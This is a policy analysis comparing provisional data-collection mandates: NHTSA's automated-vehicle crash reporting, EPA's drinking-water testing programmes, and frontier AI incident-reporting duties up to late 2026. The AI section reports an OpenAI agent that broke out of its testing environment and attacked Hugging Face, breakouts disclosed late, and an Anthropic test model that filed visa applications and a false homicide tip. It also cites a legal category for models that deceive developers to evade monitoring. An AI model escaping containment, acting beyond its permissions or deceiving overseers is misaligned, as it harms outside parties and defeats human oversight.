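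On 4 March 2026, two days before the third anniversary, NHTSA asked in the Federal Register for comments on extending a "currently approved" collection. That was too late for the ordinary renewal timetable. In its next notice, on 26 May, NHTSA asked OMB for the "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" collection.

The change in wording indicates that the approval lapsed between the two notices, although neither gives the date. The comment period for the second notice ran until late June, so the gap probably lasted at least three months. No OMB decision on the request has been found.

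A company that failed to report a crash during the gap could use the lapse as a defence against a penalty. The exception for duties that a statute imposes directly probably does not apply, even if NHTSA argues that Congress authorised the order, because the Safety Act lets the agency demand reports but does not itself require these ones. Companies seem to have kept reporting, since NHTSA has published data up to 15 May 2026, more than two months after the third anniversary of the approval.

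With a permanent rule, NHTSA would no longer have to renew the order, though it would still have to renew OMB's approval. The rule could also bind new companies without NHTSA having to serve each one with an order. NHTSA announced plans for such a rule while the 2023 version of the order was still in force. It intended to publish a proposal that November, well before the order's expiry in April 2026, according to the law firm Honigman's alert *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. The agency extended the order instead. At the end of July 2026 it was still drafting the proposal, and no proposed rule has come to light since. As with TSA's pipeline directives, the agency could renew the interim requirement, so it no longer faced a deadline that might have forced it to adopt a permanent one.

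### What the industry, insurers and consumer groups wanted

The March 2026 notice drew 14 comments, four of them from one person. Most supported keeping the order for another three years, with changes. The table shows which subjects the main organisations raised, according to NHTSA's reply.

| Organisation | Subjects raised | NHTSA's response |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Automotive Innovation, for manufacturers | Definitions of "crash" and "notice"; which companies must report; what they must report; burden estimates; five business days instead of five calendar days | Kept all of these as they were |
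| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, for insurers | What companies must report; public access to the data and their accuracy | No new reporting duties; will consider better ways to present the data |
| Consumer Reports | Definitions; public access to the data and their accuracy | Kept the definitions; will keep reviewing what it can release |
| State transport and motor vehicle agencies | What companies must report; public access to the data; burden estimates | No new reporting duties; cannot give states confidential information |

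Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported the extension and called mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's safety work. The state agencies that commented included Virginia's and Texas's transport departments and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (2026), whose members license drivers and register vehicles. One commenter wanted to exempt Level 2 systems entirely. NHTSA refused because Level 2 reports had informed many investigations and the technology was still changing.

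The agency also rejected requests to make companies report mileage, near misses, detailed traffic conditions and crashes that the automation had prevented, and to require independent verification of reports. It argued mainly that the order is an early-warning system for defects and "not currently a program designed to support" like-for-like comparisons between technologies. Investigators following up a crash can ask the company for its mileage if they need it.

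Asking for more information after a crash works well when investigating a particular defect. It also makes sense for verification in general, since checking each report first would delay the warning. It works less well for mileage. Monthly figures from 110 companies would mean 1,320 entries a year. Even if each took two hours, the time NHTSA allows for a crash report, they would add 2,640 hours, or about 14 per cent of its current estimate. If NHTSA asks for mileage only after a crash, it also gets figures only for companies already under suspicion and has nothing to compare them to.

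Near misses are harder to specify because an automated car may brake firmly many times a day, and companies would need a common definition of which events were close enough to report. NHTSA could start with a narrow definition that a computer can apply, such as braking above a set force while a pedestrian is within a set distance. Even that could produce more reports than the agency's staff could read, so NHTSA would probably have to collect totals instead of individual accounts.

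### From crash reports to a driving standard

The order helps NHTSA enforce the existing duty to recall vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk, but it does not commit the agency to writing a safety standard from the data. The planned rule would make the reporting permanent without setting a standard for how safely an automated car must drive.

NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024), known as AV STEP, proposed a voluntary framework for evaluating and overseeing vehicles with automated driving systems. The programme could have given NHTSA more detail than a crash form can about how companies test and operate their vehicles, but only for companies that chose to join. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026.

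By then NHTSA had begun work on a compulsory standard. On 10 March 2026 it announced a rulemaking, number 2127-AM99, to set performance requirements for automated driving systems using tests of their behavior. By law a federal vehicle safety standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and be stated in objective terms. The test procedure must also let a manufacturer check for itself whether its vehicle complies.

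Crash reports can help with the first of those conditions and with the choice of tests. If several companies report that their cars struck pedestrians who stepped out from behind parked vans, NHTSA has evidence of a need and a scenario to reproduce on a track. The reports are much less useful for setting the pass mark. To decide how fast the car should be travelling in the test and how soon it must brake, engineers need to know how often the same situation arises without a crash and what the car does then. NHTSA declined to collect data on these near misses and successful interventions in May 2026, two months after announcing the rulemaking. It could still get such data from track tests, simulations or special requests to companies.

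The vehicle rules that NHTSA has proposed so far draw on research into existing standards rather than on crash reports. In 2026 it proposed to exempt vehicles without manual controls from requirements such as windscreen wipers and a display of the selected gear, and to adapt the brake standard for them. A multi-year research project had identified which existing standards were obstacles to such designs. Engineers could do this by reading the standards and examining the vehicles, without knowing how often the vehicles crashed.

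International rules may shape the American standard more than the crash reports do. On 24 June 2026 the United States joined China, Japan and Europe in voting for a global technical regulation on automated driving. The draft that NHTSA took comments on would require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and be able to monitor its vehicles after they go on sale. NHTSA said these comments could also influence its own future rules. If the American standard required similar monitoring, manufacturers might have to gather the exposure data that the Standing General Order leaves out.

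In the meantime, NHTSA can set conditions for some automated vehicles one company at a time. A manufacturer needs an exemption to sell a vehicle that does not meet existing federal standards or to put it into commercial service. Since June 2025 the agency has been willing to grant exemptions with operating terms it can change later, so a service might begin at low speed in one district and expand as the system improves. The FAA similarly allows limited operations under cautious temporary rules. NHTSA could require mileage and near-miss reports as a condition of expansion, at least from companies that need an exemption. A car that already meets the federal standards does not need one, even if it has an automated driving system.

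## Turning the collected data into a standard: drinking water

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used collected data to set permanent standards for two groups of drinking-water contaminants. Large water systems tested for microbes and the chemical by-products of disinfection under a 1996 rule, and EPA issued two permanent rules in January 2006. Systems later tested for PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, and EPA set limits on some of them in April 2024. Neither case shows how an open-ended mandate works, because the 1996 collection had an end date and the PFAS collections run in fixed cycles.

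### Chlorine, microbes and by-products

Chlorine kills most of the microbes that once made tap water dangerous, but it also reacts with organic matter in the water to form by-products, some of which may cause cancer. EPA's *Information Collection Rule* (1996), a summary for the public, explains that adding more disinfectant is usually the cheapest way to control microbes but tends to create more by-products. Using less is the easiest way to reduce them, but it lets more microbes survive. A regulator that tightened the rule for one risk without knowing enough about the other could make the water more dangerous.

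In 1992 EPA brought together water suppliers, state and local agencies, environmental groups and consumer groups to negotiate a solution. Several negotiators thought nobody knew enough about the by-products' health effects, how much of them people drank or how well treatment removed them, according to EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (1994), which proposed the data collection. In 1993 the group agreed on modest interim rules, intensive data collection, and longer-term rules if the data justified them.

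The water suppliers made their support conditional on EPA controlling the quality of the data and finding more money for research, especially on health effects. In May 1993 the negotiators from outside EPA asked the administration and Congress for $4 million a year for five years, and the industry's research foundation had offered up to $2 million a year if the government contributed twice as much. Some negotiators feared that without federal money for research and data management, the suppliers' test results would be of little use. Their concern was reasonable, because a count of parasites in a river cannot show how many people will fall ill.

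### Who sampled, and at what cost

EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (1996), the final version of the collection rule, divided water systems into three classes.

| Water system | Monthly tests for 18 months | Treatment studies |
|---|---|---|
| Surface water, at least 100,000 people | By-products and microbes | Yes |
| Groundwater only, at least 100,000 people | By-products | Yes |
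| Groundwater, 50,000 to 99,999 people | None | Yes |

In the treatment studies, water systems ran small trials to see how well activated carbon or membranes removed the organic matter from which by-products form. EPA exempted plants whose water already had little organic matter or few by-products. Some other plants could apply to pay $100,000 or $300,000 into a shared research fund instead of running trials.

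EPA estimated the total cost at $129 million over three years, with a range of $117 million to $148 million. The treatment studies made up $57 million, testing for by-products $37.5 million and testing for microbes $17.2 million. Electronic reporting and preparation accounted for the rest. EPA said in its public summary that it expected about 500 utilities to take part, but it based the cost estimate in the rule on 422 systems, which works out to an average of about $306,000 each. NHTSA's crash reports are far cheaper because they describe events that companies often learn about anyway, whereas the water systems had to pay laboratories to produce most of the data.

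The data collection rule expired on 31 December 2000, but each water system could stop once it had finished its own tests and studies. EPA ran the programme itself instead of leaving it to the states, because many states could not set it up in time and the data had to be uniform across the country.

Testing did not protect anyone in the meantime, so EPA issued separate interim rules in December 1998. One required surface-water systems that filtered their water and served at least 10,000 people to remove 99 per cent of *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that chlorine barely affects. The other lowered the limits on by-products. EPA extended similar microbial protection to smaller systems in 2002. The interim rules had no end date, and the 2006 rules added to them instead of replacing them altogether. Because these protections were in separate rules, EPA could let the data-collection requirement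 expire without weakening them.

### Counting a parasite that laboratories often missed

In 1993 *Cryptosporidium* made an estimated 403,000 people ill in Milwaukee, and at least 50 people with severely weakened immune systems died. It was also the hardest thing to measure. When EPA gave laboratories samples containing a known number of the parasites, the laboratories detected only 5 to 21 per cent of them.

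EPA went ahead because it wanted a national estimate and did not intend to judge individual plants by the results. It calculated that an average recovery rate of 8 per cent would be enough, since more than 300 systems would submit data.

An example with an invented sample size shows why it helps to combine results from many plants. Suppose a river contains 0.05 parasites per litre, close to the typical level EPA eventually found. A laboratory that examines 10 litres and recovers 8 per cent of the parasites will count an average of 0.04 per sample, or 0.72 over 18 monthly samples. If the parasites are randomly distributed, there is a 49 per cent chance of finding none, so about half of all plants with this source water would appear to have clean water. Together, however, 350 such plants would find about 252 parasites, with a random error of about 12 per cent either way. EPA could correct that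 total for the recovery rate to estimate the true average.

The correction works only if the agency knows the recovery rate. If the true rate were 16 per cent, dividing by 8 per cent would make the estimate twice as high as it should be. More samples would not reveal the error, because it would affect them all.

EPA therefore required laboratories to pass inspections and performance tests, and it paid for supplementary surveys. For these surveys, a random sample of 40 large and 40 medium-sized systems tested their source water twice a month for a year, using a better method. They found the parasite in 85 per cent of sources. Because a sensitive test repeated 24 times will detect even a low concentration, EPA also had to estimate how much of the parasite was present.

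### What the findings changed

The table sets the main findings beside the changes EPA made in January 2006.

| Finding | Change in the rules |
|---|---|
| Most sources had little *Cryptosporidium*, but a few had much more | Extra treatment only for filtered systems with high levels |
| Unfiltered systems typically delivered more of the parasite than filtered ones | Every unfiltered system must inactivate at least 99 per cent |
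| Some sites regularly exceeded the by-product limits while the system's average complied | Each monitoring site must meet the limits |
| The highest by-product levels were often not where systems expected them | Systems must look for their worst sites and monitor there |
| Single samples could be up to 75 per cent above the limits in systems that complied | Systems must review their operations when by-products exceed set levels |

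When EPA wrote the interim rule on microbes, it had only local and regional studies, which gave a median of 2.3 parasites per litre of source water. The new national data gave about 0.05, according to EPA's *Long Term 2 Enhanced Surface Water Treatment Rule* (2006). A permanent rule based on the earlier figure might have required expensive treatment at plants that did not need it.

But research with human volunteers had meanwhile shown that the parasite was more infectious than EPA had assumed. The agency's estimate of the chance of infection from swallowing one parasite rose from 0.4 per cent to between 4 and 16 per cent, depending on the model. Multiplying concentration by infectivity gives a rough measure of the risk from a litre of untreated water. For the typical source, this measure fell from 0.0092 to between 0.002 and 0.008. But for a source with one parasite per litre, it would be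 between 0.04 and 0.16, at least four times the old figure for a typical source.

EPA responded by sorting filtered systems into four categories. It expected most to fall into the lowest, which requires no extra treatment. Systems in the other three must generally cut the parasite by a further 90 to 99.7 per cent. EPA needed both the concentration data from the mandate and the infectivity data from the volunteer studies. The lower concentrations alone would have wrongly suggested that existing treatment was more than adequate, and the higher infectivity alone would have wrongly suggested that every system needed more.

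Unfiltered systems had cleaner source water, with a median of 0.0079 parasites per litre. But EPA estimated that an ordinary filtration plant removes about 99.9 per cent of parasites, which would reduce 0.05 per litre to 0.00005. On those figures, a typical unfiltered system without other treatment would deliver more than 100 times as many parasites per litre as a filtered one.

The rule requires treatment instead of setting a limit on *Cryptosporidium* in tap water. EPA was aiming for less than one infectious parasite in 10,000 litres, and no approved method could routinely measure so few. The Safe Drinking Water Act allows this approach when measurement is not feasible. Systems test the source water, where the parasite is easier to find, and then apply the treatment their category requires.

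The national data could not be used to assign individual plants to categories, so the permanent rule began with more testing. Large systems had to test their source water for two years. Small filtered systems could start with a year of cheaper tests for the bacterium *E. coli*, and had to test for the parasite only if those results were high. The rule requires a second round of testing about six and a half years after the first, in case the water has changed.

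EPA's *Stage 2 Disinfectants and Disinfection Byproducts Rule* (2006) kept the existing limits of 0.080 milligrams per litre for one group of by-products and 0.060 for another, but applied them to the annual average at each monitoring site instead of the average across the system. If a system's four sites had annual averages of 0.050, 0.060, 0.070 and 0.120 for the first group, the system-wide average would be 0.075. The system would have complied with the old rule even though people near the fourth site were drinking water 50 per cent above the limit. Under the new rule, the fourth site fails. A lower limit on the system-wide average would also have caught this system, but it could have imposed costs on others whose levels were steady and acceptable at every site.

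In more than half the samples, by-product levels were highest somewhere other than where water had spent longest in the pipes, which is where water systems had expected the peak. The new rule therefore required most systems either to monitor for a year or to study their own network before choosing permanent monitoring sites.

The data did not settle how dangerous the by-products were. EPA concluded that studies supported a possible link with bladder cancer but did not prove that chlorinated water caused it, and the evidence on risks in pregnancy was inconsistent. More than 260 million Americans drank disinfected water, so even a small risk to each person could have harmed many. When EPA decided to act on the highest exposures, it was judging how much uncertainty to tolerate.

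### From mandate to standard

Nine years and almost eight months passed between the collection rule of 14 May 1996 and the first of the two permanent rules on 4 January 2006. Sampling was supposed to take only 18 months. An advisory committee of 21 organisations spent ten meetings reviewing the evidence before reaching agreement in September 2000. EPA then took nearly three years to propose the rules and more than two years to finish them, so over half the time came after the committee had agreed. By the reasoning in the invented example earlier, each year of delay did some harm.

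Congress had set a deadline for the by-products rule of 18 months after EPA issued the microbial rule for small systems, which made it due in July 2003. EPA published its proposal the next month and issued the final rule about two and a half years after the deadline.

The data also came too late for the first decision they were meant to inform. EPA had planned to publish an analysis of the first eight months of results, then wait for all 18 months of results before changing the rule on microbes. But it obtained the national survey results only after issuing the interim rule in December 1998. Even on the original timetable, the last results would have arrived at about the time EPA published the interim rule, because sampling would have run from early 1997 to mid-1998 and EPA expected reporting and quality checks to add about six months.

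### PFAS and the cost of a high reporting threshold

Every five years, EPA chooses up to 30 unregulated contaminants and requires water systems to test for them. The 2013 to 2015 round included six PFAS. Every system serving more than 10,000 people tested for them, as did a representative sample of 800 smaller systems. About 2 per cent of systems reported PFOA and a similar share reported PFOS, the two most studied PFAS.

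Those shares depended on the reporting thresholds. Systems reported PFOA only at 20 nanograms per litre or more, and PFOS only at 40 or more. The thresholds had seemed low enough because EPA's provisional health advisories of 2009 were 400 for PFOA and 200 for PFOS. But in April 2024 EPA set limits of 4 for each. A sample with 15 nanograms per litre of PFOA and 30 of PFOS would have counted as clean in the first round, although it had almost four times the later limit for PFOA and more than seven times the limit for PFOS.

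The table uses invented figures for PFOA in two regions with 1,000 water systems each.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Systems at 20 or more | 20 | 20 |
| Systems above 4 but below 20 | 30 | 180 |
| Systems at 4 or less | 950 | 800 |
| Share reporting PFOA in the first round | 2% | 2% |
| Share above the later limit | 5% | 20% |

The first round would have produced identical results in both regions, even though four times as many systems would need treatment in Region B than in the other. Testing more systems at the same threshold would not have revealed this difference. EPA could have recovered some of the missing information only if laboratories had kept reliable readings from below the threshold.

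To set the limits, EPA combined evidence on health, measurement, treatment and occurrence. It judged PFOA and PFOS likely to cause cancer and set a health goal of zero for both. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires an enforceable limit to be as close to the health goal as feasible, and EPA considered 4 nanograms per litre the lowest concentration that laboratories across the country could measure reliably. Activated carbon and other treatments could reach that level. To estimate how many systems would need treatment and what it would cost, EPA used a statistical model that combined the first round with results from states that had tested at lower thresholds, which helped fill the gap left by the federal thresholds.

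The second round, from 2023 to 2025, lowered the reporting threshold to 4 for both chemicals. It covered 29 PFAS and extended the testing to every system serving at least 3,300 people, plus a sample of smaller ones. Such data can distinguish Region A from Region B. But EPA issued the limits about 16 months into the 36-month round, so it could use the complete results only to check its estimates afterwards.

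The 2024 rule also limited three other PFAS and certain mixtures. In May 2025 EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but planned to give water systems until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet them. It also said it intended to rescind the other limits. In September 2025 it asked the federal appeals court hearing challenges to the rule to strike down the parts it no longer supported.

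Rescinding a drinking-water limit is legally difficult because the Safe Drinking Water Act requires each revision of a standard to maintain or increase the protection of public health. An agency under such a law has a stronger reason to collect good data first, since it may be unable to relax the standard if the risk turns out to be smaller than it thought.

### Tests for a sound conversion

In 1994, before collecting the data, EPA described how it would respond to different results for *Giardia*, another waterborne parasite. Guidance might be enough if only a few systems had high concentrations in their source water, but EPA would consider a stricter rule if many did. In its example, a source with fewer than one parasite per 100 litres would need 99.9 per cent removal, and each tenfold increase in concentration would add another nine, up to 99.9999 per cent. EPA also listed ways to summarise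 the samples, such as the average or the highest value. The final rule used a different parasite and different categories but still matched treatment to contamination. An agency that cannot write down which results would lead to which rule is probably not ready to choose what companies should report.

An agency chooses a reporting threshold before it knows the eventual limit, so it needs to set the threshold well below any likely limit. The PFAS thresholds were 20 times lower than the health advisory for PFOA and five times lower for PFOS, but neither margin was enough. EPA's estimate of the infectivity of *Cryptosporidium* also rose at least tenfold. The safest course is to collect readings down to the lowest level the method can reliably measure, even if they seem too low to matter. If no method can measure low enough levels, the agency may have to regulate treatment instead, as EPA did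 with *Cryptosporidium*.

**The sample was representative.** EPA first proposed including surface-water systems serving as few as 10,000 people, but raised the minimum to 100,000 because it doubted that enough laboratories could do the work. This left no microbial data from areas such as the upper Great Plains and the Rocky Mountains, where no surface-water system served that many people. The supplementary surveys were meant to help fill such gaps. A random sample of 80 systems can be a better guide to the whole industry than mandatory reports from the 300 largest, especially if those draw on different rivers or have better equipment. The agency can still require every system in the sample to report, which avoids the bias of relying on volunteers.

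**EPA published its data and analysis.** It planned to put the results online about two months after receiving them, in a form that anyone could download and analyse, and later made them available in its Envirofacts database. In the 2006 rule, EPA also explained how it had corrected for parasites that laboratories missed, and gave results from several models of infectivity, including those with the highest and lowest average risks. Raw data alone would not have shown how the agency moved from water samples to treatment categories. With the explanation, a water supplier that disagreed with the standard could identify the assumption it disputed and work out how much difference it made.

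## Reporting duties for frontier AI up to December 2026

Frontier AI developers must already report serious incidents in California and the European Union, and a similar duty begins in New York on 1 January 2027. The US government has also tried twice to create a national duty. President Biden's lasted less than 15 months, and a White House task force announced another in October 2026 without naming a law that authorizes it. None of these duties is a full provisional mandate, because none commits a regulator to writing a safety standard based on the reports. A Senate bill would come much closer.

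### The federal attempt of 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies training or planning to train such a model had to describe the training and their defences against theft. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power.

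The Commerce Department drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry. The reports began in January 2024. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) described them as the first formal programme for sharing safety information between some leading developers and the federal government. Industry groups objected that a government review would slow innovation. A Commerce spokesperson declined to name the companies covered, so outsiders could not check whether a particular company had complied.

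The order set provisional thresholds that applied until Commerce set its own. The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps), or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences, and clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. The order used training compute as a stand-in for danger, which nobody could yet measure well. Compute is useful for this because a company can calculate it before training starts. But two models trained with the same compute may differ greatly in ability, and better methods let later developers reach the same ability with less compute.

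In September 2024, BIS, the export-control bureau within the Commerce Department, proposed a permanent reporting rule that would have kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

1. About two weeks after each quarter ended, a company would notify BIS if it had crossed a threshold during the quarter or planned to within the next six months.
2. BIS would send the company questions about training, security, control of the weights and test results.
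3. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days for any follow-up questions.
4. For the next seven quarters, the company would either report new activity or confirm that it had none.

The last step resembles the "nothing to report" form that NHTSA dropped in 2025.

The six-month look-ahead mattered because a company could start and finish a reportable training run between two quarterly notices. A cluster at the reporting threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in 29 days at 40 per cent of that speed. If a company decided on a run at the start of a quarter and began at once, BIS might not hear of it for more than three months, and might wait another month for test results.

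BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Executive Order 14110 that day, which removed the basis for the reporting programme. Executive Order 14179, issued later that month, required agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order. Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders* describes Executive Order 14179 as a direction to develop a national strategy for American dominance in AI. No final version of the BIS rule has been found.

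The reporting duty had no end date, but a president could end it in a day because it was based on an executive order. Repealing a final rule would normally have required another rulemaking. BIS published its proposed rule more than ten months after Biden's order, when he had about four months left in office. The FAA needed far longer than that to finish its powered-lift rule.

BIS wanted the information mainly to judge whether American industry could meet the needs of national defence. Officials might have used the answers to write safety rules later, but neither the order nor the proposal was designed to produce a safety standard or committed them to writing one.

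### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the Biden order, and counts compute used for later modifications as well as the original training.

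The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

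A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Only the fourth category covers near misses, and it covers few of them. A model that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone might not meet any of the four definitions.

SB 53 also revives something like the quarterly reports that BIS proposed. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the state another reasonable schedule. The state can learn of dangers from these summaries before an incident occurs, but it may struggle to compare companies because each one decides how to assess the risk.

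The reporting duty has no end date. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents with company names removed. Outsiders could use these summaries to press for better rules. The original reports are exempt from California's public records law. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department has to consider new evidence, national and international standards, and whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it. The legislature then decides whether to act. The review covers only who must report, not the definition of a critical safety incident,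 which determines what they report.

SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or even guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are equivalent to the state's or stricter. Developers can then comply with the federal requirements instead. The state law could therefore serve as an interim measure until a national duty exists, though nothing obliges the federal government to create one.

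New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours. The governor signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought much of it into line with California's law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Like California's reporting duty, New York's has no end date and does not commit the state to using the incident reports to write a further safety standard.

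A short reporting deadline helps only once the developer has noticed an incident. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 August and staff find the evidence on 25 September. New York would require a report by 28 September and California by 10 October, but neither deadline would include the nearly two months before discovery. A duty to search logs regularly might shorten the total delay more than cutting the deadline from 15 days to three.

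### The European duty

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models a year later. A separate article of the Act covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring.

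"Without undue delay" is vague, so a code of practice published in July 2025 sets deadlines for developers that sign it. Their first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in another way that they meet the Act's binding duty.

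The code is provisional in that the Act lets developers rely on it to show compliance until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard, a technical standard that gives companies a recognised way to meet a legal requirement. The detailed means of meeting the duty will then change, but the duty is permanent. The standards bodies could learn from the incident reports, but the Act does not require them to base the standard on that evidence, and confidentiality may prevent them from seeing much of it.

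The Commission can also change the compute threshold as technology develops, without a new act of the European Parliament. It must evaluate the whole Act at set intervals. Europe therefore has more ways to revise its reporting duty than California has, but no deadline for using the reports to set a new safety requirement.

### How the White House came to demand reports

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reported that in June the president signed an order under which developers could choose to let the government test new models up to 30 days before release. The administration then drew up a framework for overseeing the most powerful models. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the framework had no process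 for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models caused before release.

Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had broken out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months later. In some cases they did so only after independent researchers had found the breakouts, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

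On 29 September, the president and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes commitments to monitor models in training and use, set up an internal team to check the controls, and bring in outside auditors. On 4 October, the president announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

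The Force took its first action within a week. On Thursday 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August and one in May. Officials said they had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked the department's systems. Police in Philadelphia also said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model.

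The next day, the leaders of the Force issued a statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). They wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that "This notification and remediation process is not optional." In Anthropic's case, they wanted notice to go to the affected organisations and the public as well as the government. The demand covers all AI companies, but the officials did not define an incident, specify a reporting form or an office to receive it, state a penalty or set an end date. Gold (2026) called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

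Anthropic had found the events in late September. If it found them on 25 September, it told the State Department 13 days later, within California's deadline but well past New York's. But probably neither deadline would have applied, because false visa applications and a false tip do not fit California's definition of a critical safety incident unless someone is hurt. The October statement is broad enough to cover them. This would let the government learn about near misses, but a company could also read "incidents" to mean every error its model makes.

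The Force formally adopted its charter soon afterwards, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the Force, began working out a reporting process with the companies. He could draw on definitions of an incident and a near miss published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At the Force's meeting on 12 November he described progress towards national standards for developers' incident reports, but no finished process has appeared.

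### The November advice on liability

The same November meeting produced advice to limit companies' legal exposure for 12 months. Accounts differ on which companies would benefit. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk's *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relayed a Bloomberg report, presented the advice as an incentive for AI companies to report serious security incidents. It cited an unnamed official who said agencies might extend the relief beyond the first 12 months.

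Most other accounts describe relief for the victims of attacks. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), a summary of a think-tank newsletter, refers to companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. The Force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith. Geller similarly writes in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the Force wanted regulators not to punish companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. CNA's account concerns providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies.

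The difference matters because victims and developers know different things. A bank can report that an AI agent entered its network but may not know which model was responsible. The developer may have a log of everything the agent did but not know that any of it harmed a bank. If relief covers only victims such as the bank, the government would receive more reports from them but no more of the developers' records. Based on the accounts as a whole, this narrower reading is more likely, though a developer that was itself attacked might also qualify.

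Even the narrower relief fit poorly with the administration's approach in October, which relied on lawsuits to make AI companies careful. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) predicted conflicts over who would pay. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubted existing American law covers rogue AI agents. If it does, a company's opponents may use a candid incident report as evidence, so the company has a reason to write less. A fixed period of protection for honest reports could help while the government works out its rules. But agencies do not have to follow the advice, and relief from regulators would not necessarily stop a private lawsuit.

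Businesses may soon also lose an older protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields them from certain claims under wiretapping and surveillance laws when they monitor their systems for threats. When the Force met in November, the act was due to expire in December.

### The December deadlines

On 3 December the Force met the Accord's signatories and set dates for some of their commitments. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce controls that stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

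None of these steps concerns reporting incidents to the government. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still called the Accord nonbinding. Folha de Pernambuco's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* reported that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls. Auditors may find incidents that developers have missed, but those findings may reach only the board unless the companies or a new law give the government access.

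### Whether the October demand has legal force

The October statement probably has no legal force of its own. Under American law, a president's orders must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. The Force's officials cited "national security" and a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but no statute. By contrast, NHTSA could cite the Safety Act when it demanded crash reports, TSA could cite its law on urgent transport threats, and Biden's Commerce Department could cite the Defense Production Act.

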